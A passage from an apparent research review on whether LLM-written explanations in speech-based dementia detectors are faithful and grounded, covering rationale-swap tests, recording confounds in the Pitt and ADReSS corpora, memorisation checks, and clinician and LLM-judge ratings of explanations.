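Only the last two rows can distinguish between the two possibilities, because the first two are the detector's ordinary verdicts. A researcher would first keep each person's speech fixed, swap the description and count the changed verdicts, then keep the description fixed and swap the speech. Recording the probabilities would also help, since a swap can move a probability most of the way to the cut-off without changing the verdict.

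No one seems to have published this test on a speech-based dementia detector. Wang and colleagues come close by comparing DeTAiL's own rationales with Gemini's. They report the AUC for each kind of rationale but not how many individual verdicts changed, and many could change even if the AUC stayed the same.

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the test on tasks outside medicine in *Breaking the Chain*. In one task, an LLM grades a student's chemistry answer by filling in a checklist of six to eight true-or-false items, each worth a fixed number of points, and then giving a total. The researchers changed an item on the checklist, left the student's answer alone and asked for the total again. Each edit had only one right response, because the total follows from the checklist by simple addition. The other tasks involved checking claims, checking statements against tables and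 predicting a computer program's output.

Somov and colleagues tested 12 open models. They measured how often a model's answer agreed with its own checklist or other intermediate steps, and how often it agreed both before and after they edited those steps. For fact-checking, the first rate averaged about 72% and the second 49%. On three of the four tasks, the second rate was around 18 to 23 percentage points lower. The intermediate steps had some influence on the answers, but after an edit the models often kept an answer that no longer followed from them.

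Larger models weren't consistently better. On the chemistry task, where the total depends on adding up the items, the strongest models followed most edits. When a model could work out the answer directly from the input, more capable models sometimes did worse. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, was consistent with its own steps 74% of the time when predicting a program's output, but only 16% of the time when the researchers also required it to follow an edit. An LLM that can recognise dementia directly from a transcript might likewise fail to follow edits to its own description.

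Models were also more likely to follow an edit that introduced a mistake than one that corrected a mistake. A clinician may therefore not be able to fix a wrong verdict by correcting the description.

Most of the problem disappeared when the LLM passed its checklist to an external program that calculated the answer, so some of the original failures were probably calculation errors rather than failures to use the checklist. This also supports the scores-only design, which likewise leaves the final step to a separate program. Training models to follow edited steps also helped considerably, but firmer instructions helped only a little.

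A swap test on a dementia detector would need two precautions that these tasks didn't. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark that inserts altered reasoning into a model's output, counts the reasoning as influential if the insertion changes either the later reasoning or the answer. By that standard, a description could count as influential only because its last sentence gave away the diagnosis. Researchers should remove phrases such as "consistent with Alzheimer's disease" before swapping descriptions, because otherwise the test will show only that the detector responds to a stated diagnosis. They should also swap descriptions between people with the same diagnosis. If this changes nearly as many verdicts as swaps between people with different diagnoses, the detector is reacting to the mismatch between description and patient or to incidental wording.

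A mismatched description can also be an odd input because it may quote things the speaker never said. A researcher could avoid this with a smaller edit, such as changing "does not mention the sink" to "mentions the sink" and leaving the rest of the description alone. The reverse test would change the wording of the speech but keep its meaning. *Beyond surface form* does this by using LLMs to reword transcripts heavily. Classifiers trained on the reworded English and Portuguese transcripts detected Alzheimer's disease about as well as those trained on the originals. This shows that most of the diagnostic information survives rewording. It doesn't show that any one detector's verdict doesn't depend on the wording, because the researchers retrained the classifiers each time. Giving the reworded transcripts to a detector trained on the originals would test that.

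The test would best suit the detectors of Hsu and colleagues and Bang and colleagues, because both turn the description and the transcript into separate embeddings before combining them, so one can be swapped without new recordings or retraining. Cui and colleagues' detector doesn't need the test, because the network computes the class before it writes the explanation, so the explanation cannot affect the verdict. The main limitation would again be the number of speakers. With 48 people, an estimate that half the verdicts change would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and pairing each person with many others would not add new people. The estimate would still be precise enough to distinguish a description that controls most verdicts from one that controls almost none.

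## Audits of the recordings for clues that no description mentions

Seven of the Cookie Theft recordings in the Pitt corpus have a sampling rate of 8 kHz, so they contain no sound above 4 kHz and are muffled. The others have a rate of 44.1 kHz. All seven muffled recordings come from people with dementia or MCI. Zhao and colleagues left them out of their tests because a detector that receives audio could learn that muffled sound means impairment. Such a detector would be right about all seven people. If it also wrote a description, the text might accurately cite vague pronouns and a repeated phrase, even though the verdict came from the sampling rate.

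Testing on held-out speakers from the same archive doesn't reveal this problem, because the clue works for them too. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) suggests training a classifier on only the silent parts of the recordings. If it can predict the diagnosis, the recordings contain clues to it other than speech.

### Diagnosing dementia from silence

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) ran that check on the Pitt corpus in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's unconscious body language.

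The researchers used the timestamps in manual transcripts to split recordings of 168 patients and 99 healthy speakers into the participant's speech, the interviewer's speech and silence. They joined each recording's silent segments end to end. Then they retrained wav2vec 2.0, a model that learns from raw audio, on up to 35 seconds per person and tested it on other people. For comparison, they did the same with ADReSS, ADReSSo and a set of Mandarin descriptions of the same picture. The table gives the accuracy for each.

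| Recordings | Whole recording | Participant's speech | Silence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt, original audio | 97.2% | 90.3% | 98.9% |
| Pitt, after noise removal and volume adjustment | 82.0% | 77.4% | 63.1% |
| ADReSS | 80.7% | not tested | 56.7% |
| ADReSSo | 77.7% | not tested | 61.3% |
| Mandarin | 81.0% | 73.5% | 57.3% |

On the original Pitt audio, the model did better with silence than with speech. Removing noise and adjusting the volume cut its accuracy on silence to 63.1%, about what it would have scored by labeling everyone a patient, since 63% of the speakers were patients. These changes don't affect how long a silence lasts, so patients' longer pauses can't explain the original result. The clue must have been in the background sound or its volume. Liu and colleagues attribute the result to the recording environment but don't identify what differed, such as the room or the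 tape recorder.

They also trained a model on the participants' speech and applied it to the interviewers' speech. It correctly diagnosed the person being interviewed 83.1% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the Mandarin recordings.

These results cast doubt on any detector trained on the original Pitt audio, including one with 94.2% accuracy that Liu and colleagues cite. But Sun and colleagues found that training on the original audio gave the best results on a separate archive, which shouldn't happen if a detector relies on background noise in the Pitt recordings. Their detectors also did no better on the original Pitt audio than on a denoised version, so evidently not every detector trained on the recordings depends on the noise. The training method may explain the difference, because they kept the speech model fixed and trained only a small classifier on top of it.

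### Later audits of sound

The cleaned-up benchmarks are better but still contain clues. *The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer's Speech Datasets* (2024) reports an average AUC of up to 0.66 for classifiers that received only the non-speech parts of 158 ADReSSo recordings. One likely reason is that 16 of the healthy speakers' files, but none of the patients', use an mp3 setting that affects the level of background noise. Further noise removal didn't reliably help. The researchers now attribute their earlier excellent results on ADReSSo with wav2vec 2.0 partly to recording conditions.

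The effect was stronger in 39 Spanish recordings from Chile, where non-speech audio alone gave an average AUC of up to 0.75. Sixteen of the 21 recordings of patients had the lowest sampling rate, compared with two of the 18 recordings of healthy speakers. Converting all the files to that rate didn't remove the clue, perhaps because the recording devices differed in other ways.

Tests on silence don't show whether background sound still affects a detector's verdicts when it is also given speech. Kopar, Koudounas and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Decodability* (2026). They trained classifiers on the internal layers of speech models using ADReSSo recordings, then added artificial noise or echo to the recordings and reran the classifiers. In the most extreme comparison, noise changed 51% of the verdicts and echo changed 8%.

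The 51% comes from the model's first layer, which wasn't the layer that diagnosed best, and the strongest noise was as loud as the speech. The experiment therefore shows that noise can change a diagnosis, but not that it produced the original ones. Developers who check only whether patients' recordings are noisier than healthy speakers' could still miss this sensitivity to noise. In ADReSSo, noise had the largest effect even though its measured level didn't differ significantly between the groups.

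Changing the background sound can also shift an LLM's verdicts even when it has the transcript. Sun and colleagues gave Kimi-Audio the transcripts of the Pitt recordings with either the original or the denoised audio, and asked for a one-word verdict. The F1 for healthy speakers fell from 0.67 with the original audio to 0.23 with the denoised audio, because the model labeled many more people as having dementia. The speakers and their words were the same, so no description of their language could explain the change. Cui and colleagues built their detector on Kimi-Audio and trained the English version on denoised recordings. Their extra training may have reduced this sensitivity, but a clinic would need to check that before using the detector on unprocessed recordings.

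Other medical speech datasets may have similar problems. *All I Hear is Noise* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) tested five, covering depression, Parkinson's disease, stuttering and dysarthria (slurred or weak speech caused by nerve or muscle problems). It reports that classifiers using only silence often matched those using full recordings. Some of these comparisons are weak, because the F1 scores of 0.60 to 0.75 on the depression data are close to the 0.66 that comes from labeling everyone as not depressed, and the dysarthria dataset has only 15 speakers. The clearest result is for the stuttering recordings, where a classifier identified the recording location from silence alone with an F1 of 0.89.

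### Interviewers, transcribers and age

Interviewers prompt impaired speakers more often, so Zhao and colleagues removed the interviewer from both the audio and the transcripts of the Pitt recordings. In *Influence of the Interviewer on the Automatic Assessment of Alzheimer's Disease*, Pérez-Toro, Bayerl and colleagues (2021) classified the participants in ADReSSo's training recordings with 78% accuracy from the sound of the interviewer alone and 71% from the interviewer's words alone, compared with 83% from the participants' own speech. The number and length of the interviewers' turns both differed between the groups.

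Those figures are probably somewhat high, because the researchers tried many combinations of measures and reported the best ones. *The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer's Speech Datasets* also found that the timestamps supplied with ADReSSo were wrong for many files, so some of the "interviewer" segments may contain the participant's voice.

Extra prompts can result from a real difficulty, since interviewers who follow DementiaBank's current protocol speak up when someone falls silent for ten seconds. But Pérez-Toro and colleagues couldn't establish whether the interviewers knew the diagnosis. If the interviewers did, they may have encouraged patients more because of it. "The speaker needed frequent encouragement" would be true in either case, but it would be evidence of impairment only if the speaker's difficulty led to the prompts.

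Transcribers can introduce clues too. PROCESS-2 is a newer collection of recordings that 400 people made remotely on their own devices. Some of its transcripts mark pauses and fillers, while others are in plain prose. Zhao and colleagues found that 101 of the 200 healthy speakers have plain transcripts, compared with 12 of the 50 people with dementia. Guessing "healthy" for every plain transcript and "dementia" for every other one would give a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 63%.

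The link between fillers and dementia can reverse depending on the transcription style. In the more careful transcripts, which mark fillers, healthy speakers use 3.9 per 100 words and people with dementia use 2.8. In the plain transcripts, healthy speakers use 1.4 and people with dementia use 3.7. Combining the styles gives about 2.6 for healthy speakers and 3.0 for people with dementia, so frequent fillers look like a sign of dementia, although the more careful transcripts suggest the opposite. An LLM's description of "frequent fillers" may therefore reflect how someone transcribed the recording.

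Editing can also remove evidence. The NCMMSC-AD recordings, which Cui and colleagues used, no longer contain their original pauses. If an explanation mentions long pauses in one of them, a reviewer should check the audio, because the model may have added a symptom that it associates with dementia.

Age is another clue, since voices and vocabulary change as people get older. In Sun and colleagues' tables for the full Pitt corpus, 118 of the 309 recordings of patients come from people aged 75 or over, compared with 20 of the 243 recordings of healthy speakers. ADReSS matches the two groups exactly by age band and sex. ADReSSo is supposedly matched too, but 34 of its 122 patients are 75 or over, compared with nine of its 115 healthy speakers.

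Recordings in the Pitt corpus also differ in length, averaging 56 seconds for people with dementia and 47 for healthy speakers, according to *Dementia classification from spontaneous speech using wrapper-based feature selection* (2025). The paper mentions buzzers, traffic, ringing phones and caregivers' voices in the background. A caregiver's voice alone could be a strong clue that the speaker has dementia.

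Careful recruitment can prevent some of these differences. *Pitfalls and Limits in Automatic Dementia Assessment* (2025) uses recordings of 158 patients from a memory clinic in Nuremberg. The healthy and impaired participants came from the same pool of patients, so the two groups are less likely to differ in who interviewed them or why they came.

### Which designs are exposed

A classifier can use a clue only if the clue reaches it. The table shows how this depends on the input.

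| What the detector starts from | Background sound | Interviewer's prompts | Transcription style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual transcript | Cannot reach it | Reach it unless someone removes them | Reaches it |
| Automatic transcript | Can reach it through transcription errors | Reach it unless someone removes them | Is the same for everyone if the software is the same |
| Audio | Reaches it | Reach it unless someone removes them | Cannot reach it without a transcript |

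Xu and colleagues' detector receives only scores from a transcript, so it can't pick up tape hiss. This is an advantage over audio-based systems such as Cui and colleagues', regardless of how good the scores are. Hsu and colleagues' detector has a direct path, but that path carries only text, so the detector can't pick up the hiss either.

*The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer's Speech Datasets* recommends using only transcripts or other manually derived features when recording conditions vary. This advice doesn't fully apply to automatic transcripts, because noise can cause transcription errors that an LLM then scores as symptoms. Even a manual transcript can contain the interviewer's prompts. If there are five of them, an LLM might give the speaker worse scores for several constructs, and the classifier would then receive information about the interviewer's prompting through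 scores with clinical names.

### What word counts alone can do

Comparing a detector with a much simpler program helps show whether its accuracy comes from an LLM's clinical analysis. A good benchmark is the word-count classifier that Zhao and colleagues compared with their probes. The classifier, which had an AUC of 0.91, counts the words and pairs of adjacent words in each Pitt transcript and gives less weight to those that appear in most transcripts.

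The word counter did better than the audio LLMs' own answers on the same 107 test speakers, but it had learned from 297 labeled recordings, while the LLMs had no training on the task. The comparison therefore doesn't show that counting words is better than using an LLM. The word counter's result does mean that an AUC of about 0.9 on the Pitt corpus is weak evidence for any sophisticated explanation. The word counter ignores word order apart from adjacent pairs, so it can't measure a story's coherence or identify whom "she" refers to. If the explanation given for the verdicts of a detector with a similar AUC is poor coherence, its developers should show that coherence adds information beyond the word counts.

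The transcripts contained only the participants' words, so neither interviewers' prompts nor transcribers' annotations can explain the 0.91. Differences in age and schooling still might, because the full Pitt corpus isn't matched for either.

Word counts also work on automatic transcripts, though less well. In *Impact of automatic speech recognition quality on Alzheimer's disease detection*, the best version correctly identified 79% of patients and 74% of healthy speakers. The paper suggests that this version missed patients with milder disease who still used concrete words for things in the picture, and wrongly flagged healthy speakers who gave short or vague answers.

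### When the corpus changes

A detector that relies on the quirks of one dataset should do worse on another. Wang and colleagues trained detectors on either ADReSS or LEADS and tested them on the other, and all of them did worse than in their best tests within one dataset. DeTAiL still transferred better than a classifier without rationales, with an AUC 0.041 higher when tested on ADReSS and 0.078 higher on LEADS.

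Comparing these figures with the results within each dataset makes the first gain look less impressive. On ADReSS, changing the training data lowered DeTAiL's AUC by 0.113 and that of the classifier without rationales by 0.107, so DeTAiL was no more robust and had just started with a higher AUC. On LEADS, DeTAiL's AUC fell by only 0.060, while the other classifier's fell by 0.169. That is better evidence of robustness, although DeTAiL's LLM had also received extra training.

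Writing a rationale doesn't seem to be enough by itself to improve transfer between datasets. Another version of the LLM, trained by reinforcement learning but not on Gemini's rationales, also wrote out its reasoning before answering. When it was trained on ADReSS and tested on LEADS, its written answers had an AUC of 0.784, about the same as the classifier without rationales. Wang and colleagues didn't report how well the combination of BERT and Whisper embeddings transferred, although it had beaten DeTAiL within both datasets.

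Better transfer suggests that a detector relies less on clues peculiar to its training archive, but it could still rely on clues that both archives share, such as age. Better transfer also doesn't show that the rationale is true or that it gives the reason for the verdict. A rationale that merely reveals the LLM's guess would also transfer well, because the classifier would treat a phrase such as "a vague and incomplete account" the same way in any archive, even if the account was complete. Swapping rationales between speakers would help show whether the content of the rationales matters.

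### Whether language models have already seen the data

An LLM trained on a test transcript together with its diagnosis could recall the diagnosis and then write a convincing clinical justification for it. DementiaBank makes this less likely by requiring approval and a password for access and by forbidding researchers to repost protected data on other websites. But some transcripts have been published. Cummings analysed five in an article, including two from speakers in the ADReSS training set, and an LLM's training data may well include that article.

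LLMs can also draw on general knowledge of the task and the disease. GPT-4 listed signs of Alzheimer's disease for Heitz and colleagues without being given any transcripts. Such knowledge is legitimate, since speech therapists have it too, but it lets an LLM write a typical description of a patient that draws little on that patient's speech.

The available evidence on whether models have memorised transcripts is indirect. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, prompted without further training, did no better than chance on ADReSS (an AUC of 0.476) but reached 0.770 on the newer LEADS data. If the model had memorised transcripts, it would be expected to do better on the older ADReSS data. However, the same model reached a balanced accuracy of 74% on Pitt recordings with Zhao and colleagues' prompt, so its failure on ADReSS may be due more to the prompt than to what the model had seen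 in training.

If language models had memorised the older and much more widely used Pitt transcripts, they should do better on those than on PROCESS-2. Zhao and colleagues report results on both for eight open models. With transcripts alone, three models had a higher balanced accuracy on Pitt and five on PROCESS-2, though one of those five was only marginally higher. This gives no sign of widespread memorisation. But the PROCESS-2 test set includes only 20 people with dementia, and the eight models don't include the commercial LLMs that write most of the descriptions.

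A more direct test would be to give an LLM the first half of a Pitt transcript and check whether it reproduces the rest word for word. Many people describe the same boy and cookies, so researchers would have to look for unusual phrases and compare the results with transcripts that cannot have been in the training data. They could also ask for diagnoses from the original transcripts and from reworded versions with the same content. A large drop in accuracy on the reworded versions would suggest memorization, although the rewording could also have removed real symptoms. The safest test uses new recordings made after the LLM's training ended.

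## How clinicians rate the descriptions

Clinicians can check things that experiments on a detector can't, such as whether the features a description mentions are relevant to dementia and whether its account of the speaker is plausible. With the recording, they can also check whether the description is grounded. But their ratings can't show whether it is faithful or whether it helps anyone make better decisions.

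The table covers five studies in which clinicians rated explanations. In two of them, *NeuroXVocal* (Ntampakis, Diamantaras and colleagues, 2025) and *From Black-Box to Clinical Insight* (2026), a language model puts into words a decision that another program has already made.

| Study | Who rated | What they rated | Did they know the diagnosis? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 8 speech-language pathologists | Claude's scores and explanations for 10 transcripts | Yes, and the MMSE score | Average agreement of 3.99 out of 5 |
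| Cui and colleagues | 5 neurologists, one per sample | Explanations of 327 recordings | Not told, but could often infer it | 4.36 for relevance, 4.71 for groundedness |
| Hsu and colleagues | 2 neurologists | Pairs of explanations for 54 people | Not reported | New method preferred in 89 of 108 judgements |
| Ntampakis and colleagues | Medical experts, number not reported | Explanations for 20 people | Yes | 3.96 for clear justification |
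| *From Black-Box to Clinical Insight* | 2 primary care physicians | Structured reports | Not shown the detector's predictions | 98% agreement |

The averages aren't comparable across studies because each study asked different questions.

### How often researchers consult clinicians

Clinician ratings are still rare. Shankar and colleagues searched six databases up to May 2025 and found 13 studies that used explainable methods to detect cognitive decline from speech. Three included an expert review, three included a user study, and none reported results from real-world use. They also state that 12 of the 13 did not involve clinicians, patients or other users in design or evaluation. That figure is hard to reconcile with the number of expert reviews and user studies, but all the counts suggest that most developers never consulted a clinician.

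The review gives average ratings of 3.96 out of 5 for interpretability, 3.85 for clinical relevance and 3.70 for diagnostic usefulness. All three are averages of experts' answers in one study, *NeuroXVocal*, although the review attributes them to "studies reporting formal evaluation". They therefore don't show how experts rate explanations across the field.

In *NeuroXVocal*, a classifier predicts a diagnosis from the sound and transcript of a patient's speech. A separate language model then writes a justification using the predicted diagnosis, the speech features, the transcript and five passages retrieved from a collection of ten research papers. The average clinician rating of 3.96 is for how clearly the text justified the diagnosis, not how well it reflected how the classifier worked.

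The experts belonged to the team of one of the paper's authors. They answered ten questions about the explanations for ten patients and ten healthy people. On nine of the questions, a higher score was better. The highest average among these was 3.98, for identifying signs of the disease, and the lowest was 3.56, for whether other experts would be likely to agree. On the remaining question, the experts rated how misleading the explanations were, from 1 (not misleading) to 5 (highly misleading). The average was 2.38, about a third of the way up the scale, though Ntampakis and colleagues interpret it as minimal risk of misinterpretation.

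The experts also knew whether each speaker had Alzheimer's disease. In a published reply to the conference's reviewers, Ntampakis and colleagues explain that the questionnaire gave this information at the start of each section. Someone who already knows that a speaker has the disease may find almost any list of typical symptoms reasonable. One reviewer had asked for stronger evidence, such as data showing that clinicians diagnose more accurately with the explanations than without them, but the paper contains no such experiment.

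*From Black-Box to Clinical Insight* avoided part of this problem by hiding the detector's predictions from its two physicians, who worked independently. Its language model writes reports based on the words that SHAP highlights. The paper gives 98% agreement and a kappa of 0.85 as measures of how well the physicians agreed with the reports. Kappa normally compares two raters, though, so the figures may only show that the physicians agreed with each other.

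Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0.85 with an observed agreement of 0.98 implies a chance agreement of about 0.87. If the physicians were answering a yes-or-no question, more than nine in ten of their answers must have been the same. Presumably they approved nearly all of the reports, which is encouraging but leaves few rejected reports to show what goes wrong. In the physicians' test sessions, the software also scored 82 out of 100 for usability.

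### Eight pathologists and ten transcripts

Xu and colleagues chose ten speakers from the Pitt corpus to cover the full range of MMSE scores. They gave eight speech-language pathologists each speaker's transcript, MMSE score and diagnosis, along with Claude's output. The pathologists rated their agreement with Claude's explanations from 1 to 5 and gave a brief reason when they disagreed.

| Diagnosis | MMSE score | Average agreement | Standard deviation |
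|---|---|---|---|
| Probable Alzheimer's disease | 3 | 3.63 | 1.06 |
| Probable Alzheimer's disease | 8 | 4.75 | 0.46 |
| Probable Alzheimer's disease | 15 | 3.63 | 1.19 |
| Probable Alzheimer's disease | 16 | 3.63 | 0.74 |
| Probable Alzheimer's disease | 22 | 3.25 | 1.28 |
| Probable Alzheimer's disease | 23 | 3.88 | 0.64 |
| Healthy | 27 | 4.38 | 0.74 |
| Healthy | 29 | 4.13 | 0.64 |
| Healthy | 30 | 4.25 | 0.71 |
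| Healthy | 30 | 4.38 | 0.74 |

Average agreement ranged from 3.25 to 4.75 for patients and from 4.13 to 4.38 for healthy speakers. The range may be narrower for healthy speakers because Claude had fewer deficits to report, which left the pathologists less to dispute. They disagreed most about the explanation for the patient with an MMSE score of 22, which also had the lowest average. Ten speakers are too few to show whether explanations are worse near that score, where a screening tool is most useful, and the explanation for the patient who scored 23 received a higher average rating.

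Every average in the table is a multiple of one-eighth, so each pathologist seems to have given a single rating to the entire output for a speaker. That output included seven scores, the quotations supporting them and a summary. A pathologist who accepted six scores but thought the seventh was badly wrong would have had to combine those opinions into one number.

The pathologists often disagreed with one another. Xu and colleagues report an ICC of 0.63, which here means roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the explanations. They don't say whether it applies to one pathologist's ratings or to the average of all eight, but the averages and standard deviations in the table fit the average much better. In that case, the ICC for a single pathologist is

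0.63 ÷ (8 − 7 × 0.63) ≈ 0.18

One pathologist's ratings would therefore be a poor guide to which explanations another would prefer. This may be partly because most ratings were close to 4, so they varied little between explanations.

The pathologists' comments are more informative than their ratings. They complained about informal words, the penalty for leaving out the characters' thoughts and feelings, and overlooked causal breakdowns. They also objected that Claude had counted elliptical expressions (sentences with words left out) as signs of impairment, and they blamed vague definitions of saliency and general cognition for some misplaced evidence and overly harsh scores.

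Together, these complaints cover all seven constructs, yet average agreement was 3.99. The pathologists may have thought the problems were minor or occasional, or they may have rated a summary highly because it fitted the diagnosis they had been shown. A new group of pathologists could rate the same explanations without seeing the diagnosis or MMSE score. If agreement fell, it would mean the original ratings partly reflected what the pathologists already knew about the patients.

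The pathologists complained mostly about construct validity. They didn't report invented quotations, which suggests that Claude's explanations were reasonably well grounded in the transcripts. They couldn't check the transcripts against the recordings because they weren't given the audio. Xu and colleagues call the study preliminary and recommend a more thorough one.

### Neurologists with the recordings

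Cui and colleagues ran a much larger study that included the audio. Five neurologists assessed explanations for all 327 test samples from the two Chinese datasets. PUTH-AD had 208 samples, from 52 test participants who each did four tasks, and NCMMSC-AD had the other 119. A web page showed the neurologists the transcript, the task instructions and any picture the task used, and let them play the recording.

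After training on the criteria, the neurologists scored the explanations from 1 to 5 for clinical relevance and groundedness ("evidence faithfulness"). Clinical relevance meant whether an explanation identified features of speech associated with cognitive decline. The detector's explanations averaged 4.36 for relevance and 4.71 for groundedness. The Gemini explanations used as examples in its training averaged 4.56 and 4.70.

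The groundedness score is the best evidence so far that a detector's explanations usually describe what is on the recording. The neurologists could replay any passage, and the study included every test sample. But only one neurologist assessed each sample, so it is unknown how often two would have agreed. The neurologists also came from a hospital that employs three of the paper's authors, and they rated only explanations in Chinese. The phone maker OPPO funded the study and helped design it.

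The neurologists also corrected Gemini's explanations. The corrected versions were very similar to the originals, with a BERT-Score of 0.952. However, BERT-Score can stay high even when a small edit reverses the meaning. People who edit a text also tend to keep statements they wouldn't have written themselves, so light editing doesn't show that a neurologist would have written a similar explanation.

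The descriptions received these high ratings even though many of the detector's verdicts were wrong. When Cui and colleagues trained the detector separately for each PUTH-AD task, it chose the correct category out of three only 51% to 64% of the time. The neurologists rated descriptions from a different version, trained jointly on several datasets. Over five runs, that version's average accuracy was 54% to 63% on the four PUTH-AD tasks and 84% on NCMMSC-AD. If the run they rated was typical, about 108 of its 327 verdicts were wrong.

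Cui and colleagues asked the neurologists whether each explanation gave relevant evidence, supported by the recording, for the category the detector had chosen, not whether that category was correct. An explanation can be well grounded and still support the wrong category, as happened with the patient who described a grandmother handing over a pot.

### Whether a poor explanation could be a warning sign

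The neurologists gave statistically significantly lower relevance scores to explanations of wrong verdicts than to explanations of correct ones. Groundedness scores apparently didn't differ significantly. Cui and colleagues suggest that poor explanations could show clinicians which verdicts need closer scrutiny. This would be valuable because a detector's confidence scores can't reveal the mistakes it makes with high confidence.

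The design of the rating page makes this result harder to interpret. Cui and colleagues withheld the correct categories, but the page put Gemini's explanation, which Gemini had written to justify the correct category, above the detector's. A neurologist who had just read and corrected an argument that the speaker was healthy would have had a reason to mark down a detector's explanation that argued for MCI. A clinician using the detector wouldn't have that reason.

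Differences between the datasets could also produce the result. At the average accuracies, about 89 of the 108 wrong verdicts would come from PUTH-AD. Explanations for that dataset might get lower relevance scores for other reasons, for instance because there is less to comment on in a list of animals than in a story. Wrong verdicts would then have lower relevance scores on average, even if relevance were unrelated to correctness within any one task.

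The difference may also be too small to use. The paper's text doesn't give separate averages for correct and wrong verdicts, but the overall average of 4.36 limits how far apart they can plausibly be. If explanations of correct verdicts averaged 4.5, for example, explanations of wrong ones would average about 4.1. Most explanations in both groups would probably get a 4 or a 5, so a clinician who trusted every explanation that seemed relevant would accept most of the wrong verdicts.

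A better test would hide Gemini's explanations and compare correct and wrong verdicts within each task. It would also report what share of wrong verdicts a low score catches and how many correct ones it flags. Several neurologists would have to rate each explanation, because a warning would be of little use if it depended on which neurologist gave the score.

### Choosing between two explanations

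Hsu and colleagues asked two neurologists from medical centres in Taiwan for preferences instead of scores. For each of 54 people, the neurologists compared Hsu and colleagues' four-part analysis with an explanation from Bang and colleagues' earlier method. They received the pairs in random order and did not know which method had produced which explanation.

Two neurologists each compared the explanations in 54 cases, and they preferred the new one in 89 of their 108 judgements. One preferred it in 53 cases. The other preferred it in 36, preferred the older one in nine and called nine a tie. Even the second neurologist's 36-to-nine split would be very unlikely if the two methods were equally appealing.

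Hsu and colleagues describe this as strong agreement between the neurologists. They agreed on which method was better overall, but they gave the same answer in at most 37 of the 54 cases. Because one of them chose the new method almost every time, chance alone would produce about 35 or 36 matching answers. The study therefore supports a general preference for the new method, but it provides little evidence about which individual explanations are good.

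The neurologists didn't know which method was which, but a four-part analysis with scores is easy to tell apart from a general comment about fluency. They may have preferred the structure, whether or not the observations were more accurate. A researcher could test this by pairing each four-part analysis with a version in the same format that contains deliberate errors. Neurologists who are judging the content should reject the version with errors.

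Both systems had classified all 54 cases correctly. This kept the accuracy of the verdicts from influencing which explanation the neurologists chose, but it excluded the 17 test speakers whom at least one system had misclassified. The neurologists therefore never judged a well-organised argument for a wrong diagnosis. A format that makes correct verdicts more convincing might also make incorrect ones more convincing.

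The preference also doesn't show that the network based its verdict on the analysis, since the network did poorly when given only the analysis.

### Language models as judges

Clinicians' time is expensive, so some researchers have language models evaluate the explanations. Hsu and colleagues gave the same 54 pairs to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and asked it to compare each pair on five criteria and choose an overall winner.

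| Criterion | Older method preferred | New method preferred | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links features to the diagnosis | 3 | 31 | 20 |
| Supports claims with evidence | 16 | 38 | 0 |
| Offers clinical insight | 9 | 45 | 0 |
| Covers a range of features | 2 | 52 | 0 |
| Gives information a clinician can act on | 5 | 49 | 0 |
| Overall | 5 | 49 | 0 |

The new method led 49 to five overall, but that result doesn't show how its lead varied by criterion. The lead was largest in coverage, as is almost guaranteed when one explanation covers four features and the other mainly fluency. It was smallest in evidence, the criterion closest to groundedness.

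Gemini's overall total of 49 falls between the neurologists' totals of 53 and 36, so it would have led to the same conclusion about which method is better. Hsu and colleagues don't report whether Gemini and the neurologists chose the same explanation for each person. Gemini's confidence rating was high for all 54 choices, and it never chose an overall tie, while one neurologist chose nine. Its confidence ratings therefore can't identify the pairs that a neurologist would find hard to separate.

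The study used Gemini as the judge because GPT-4 had written its analyses, and a model may rate its own writing more highly. This was a sensible precaution, although GPT-4 had also written the explanations for the older method. The judge is more likely to be biased towards long, well-organised text, and using a different model may not remove that bias.

Language models may also score too generously. *DemMA* (2026), which presents a program that simulates conversations with dementia patients, compares language models' scores with experts' scores. The language models gave the program 4.15 to 4.29 for how realistically it played a patient, while the experts gave it 3.70. For conversation quality, the language models gave it 3.95 to 4.55 and the experts 3.75. Both groups rated the program above the alternatives, but the language models exaggerated the differences between systems.

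Simulated conversations aren't explanations of a diagnosis, so that bias may be larger or smaller for explanations. But the results suggest using language models to choose between two versions of a prompt, and clinicians to judge whether the better version is good enough. The experts in the *DemMA* study also consistently identified the main remaining weakness, which was how well the simulated patient's actions matched the situation. Such specific feedback is more useful to a developer than an average score.

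## How explanations change clinicians' decisions

A clinician can like an explanation and still make worse decisions because of it. No one appears to have published an experiment comparing clinicians' decisions about speech and dementia with and without a written explanation. Xu et al. and Cui et al. collected only clinicians' ratings.

*From Black-Box to Clinical Insight* went slightly further. Three primary care physicians and two neurologists thought aloud while trying the software, and they said its summaries could improve their decisions, but the study didn't measure whether they did. Two other physicians had reviewed 70 reports, all from recordings that the detector had classified correctly, so they had no misclassifications to catch.

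Related studies leave the same gap. *A Pilot Study on Clinician-AI Collaboration in Diagnosing Depression from Speech* (Feng, 2024) found that more explanations increased clinicians' trust in a depression detector but made the system more complex. The study was small and examined clinicians' perceptions, not the accuracy of their decisions. In *DiagnoLLM* (2025), three raters with clinical training read 60 LLM-written reports about Alzheimer's risk and accepted the prediction in every one, which is a good result only if all the predictions were correct.

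*Cerebra* (2026) measured clinicians' decisions about dementia but did not use patients' speech. Six clinicians each judged 40 patients' risk of a dementia diagnosis within three years, half of them with the help of an AI dashboard. Accuracy was 65.8% without the dashboard (79 of 120 judgements) and 83.3% with it (100 of 120). The dashboard showed the risk estimate together with the factors behind it, so it is unclear how much the explanations contributed, if anything.

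### Accurate and biased advice about hospital patients

The best-known experiment that separates the effect of AI explanations from the effect of the predictions themselves is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). Clinicians in 13 US states read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. Some of the predictions came from a model that the researchers had deliberately given a systematic bias.

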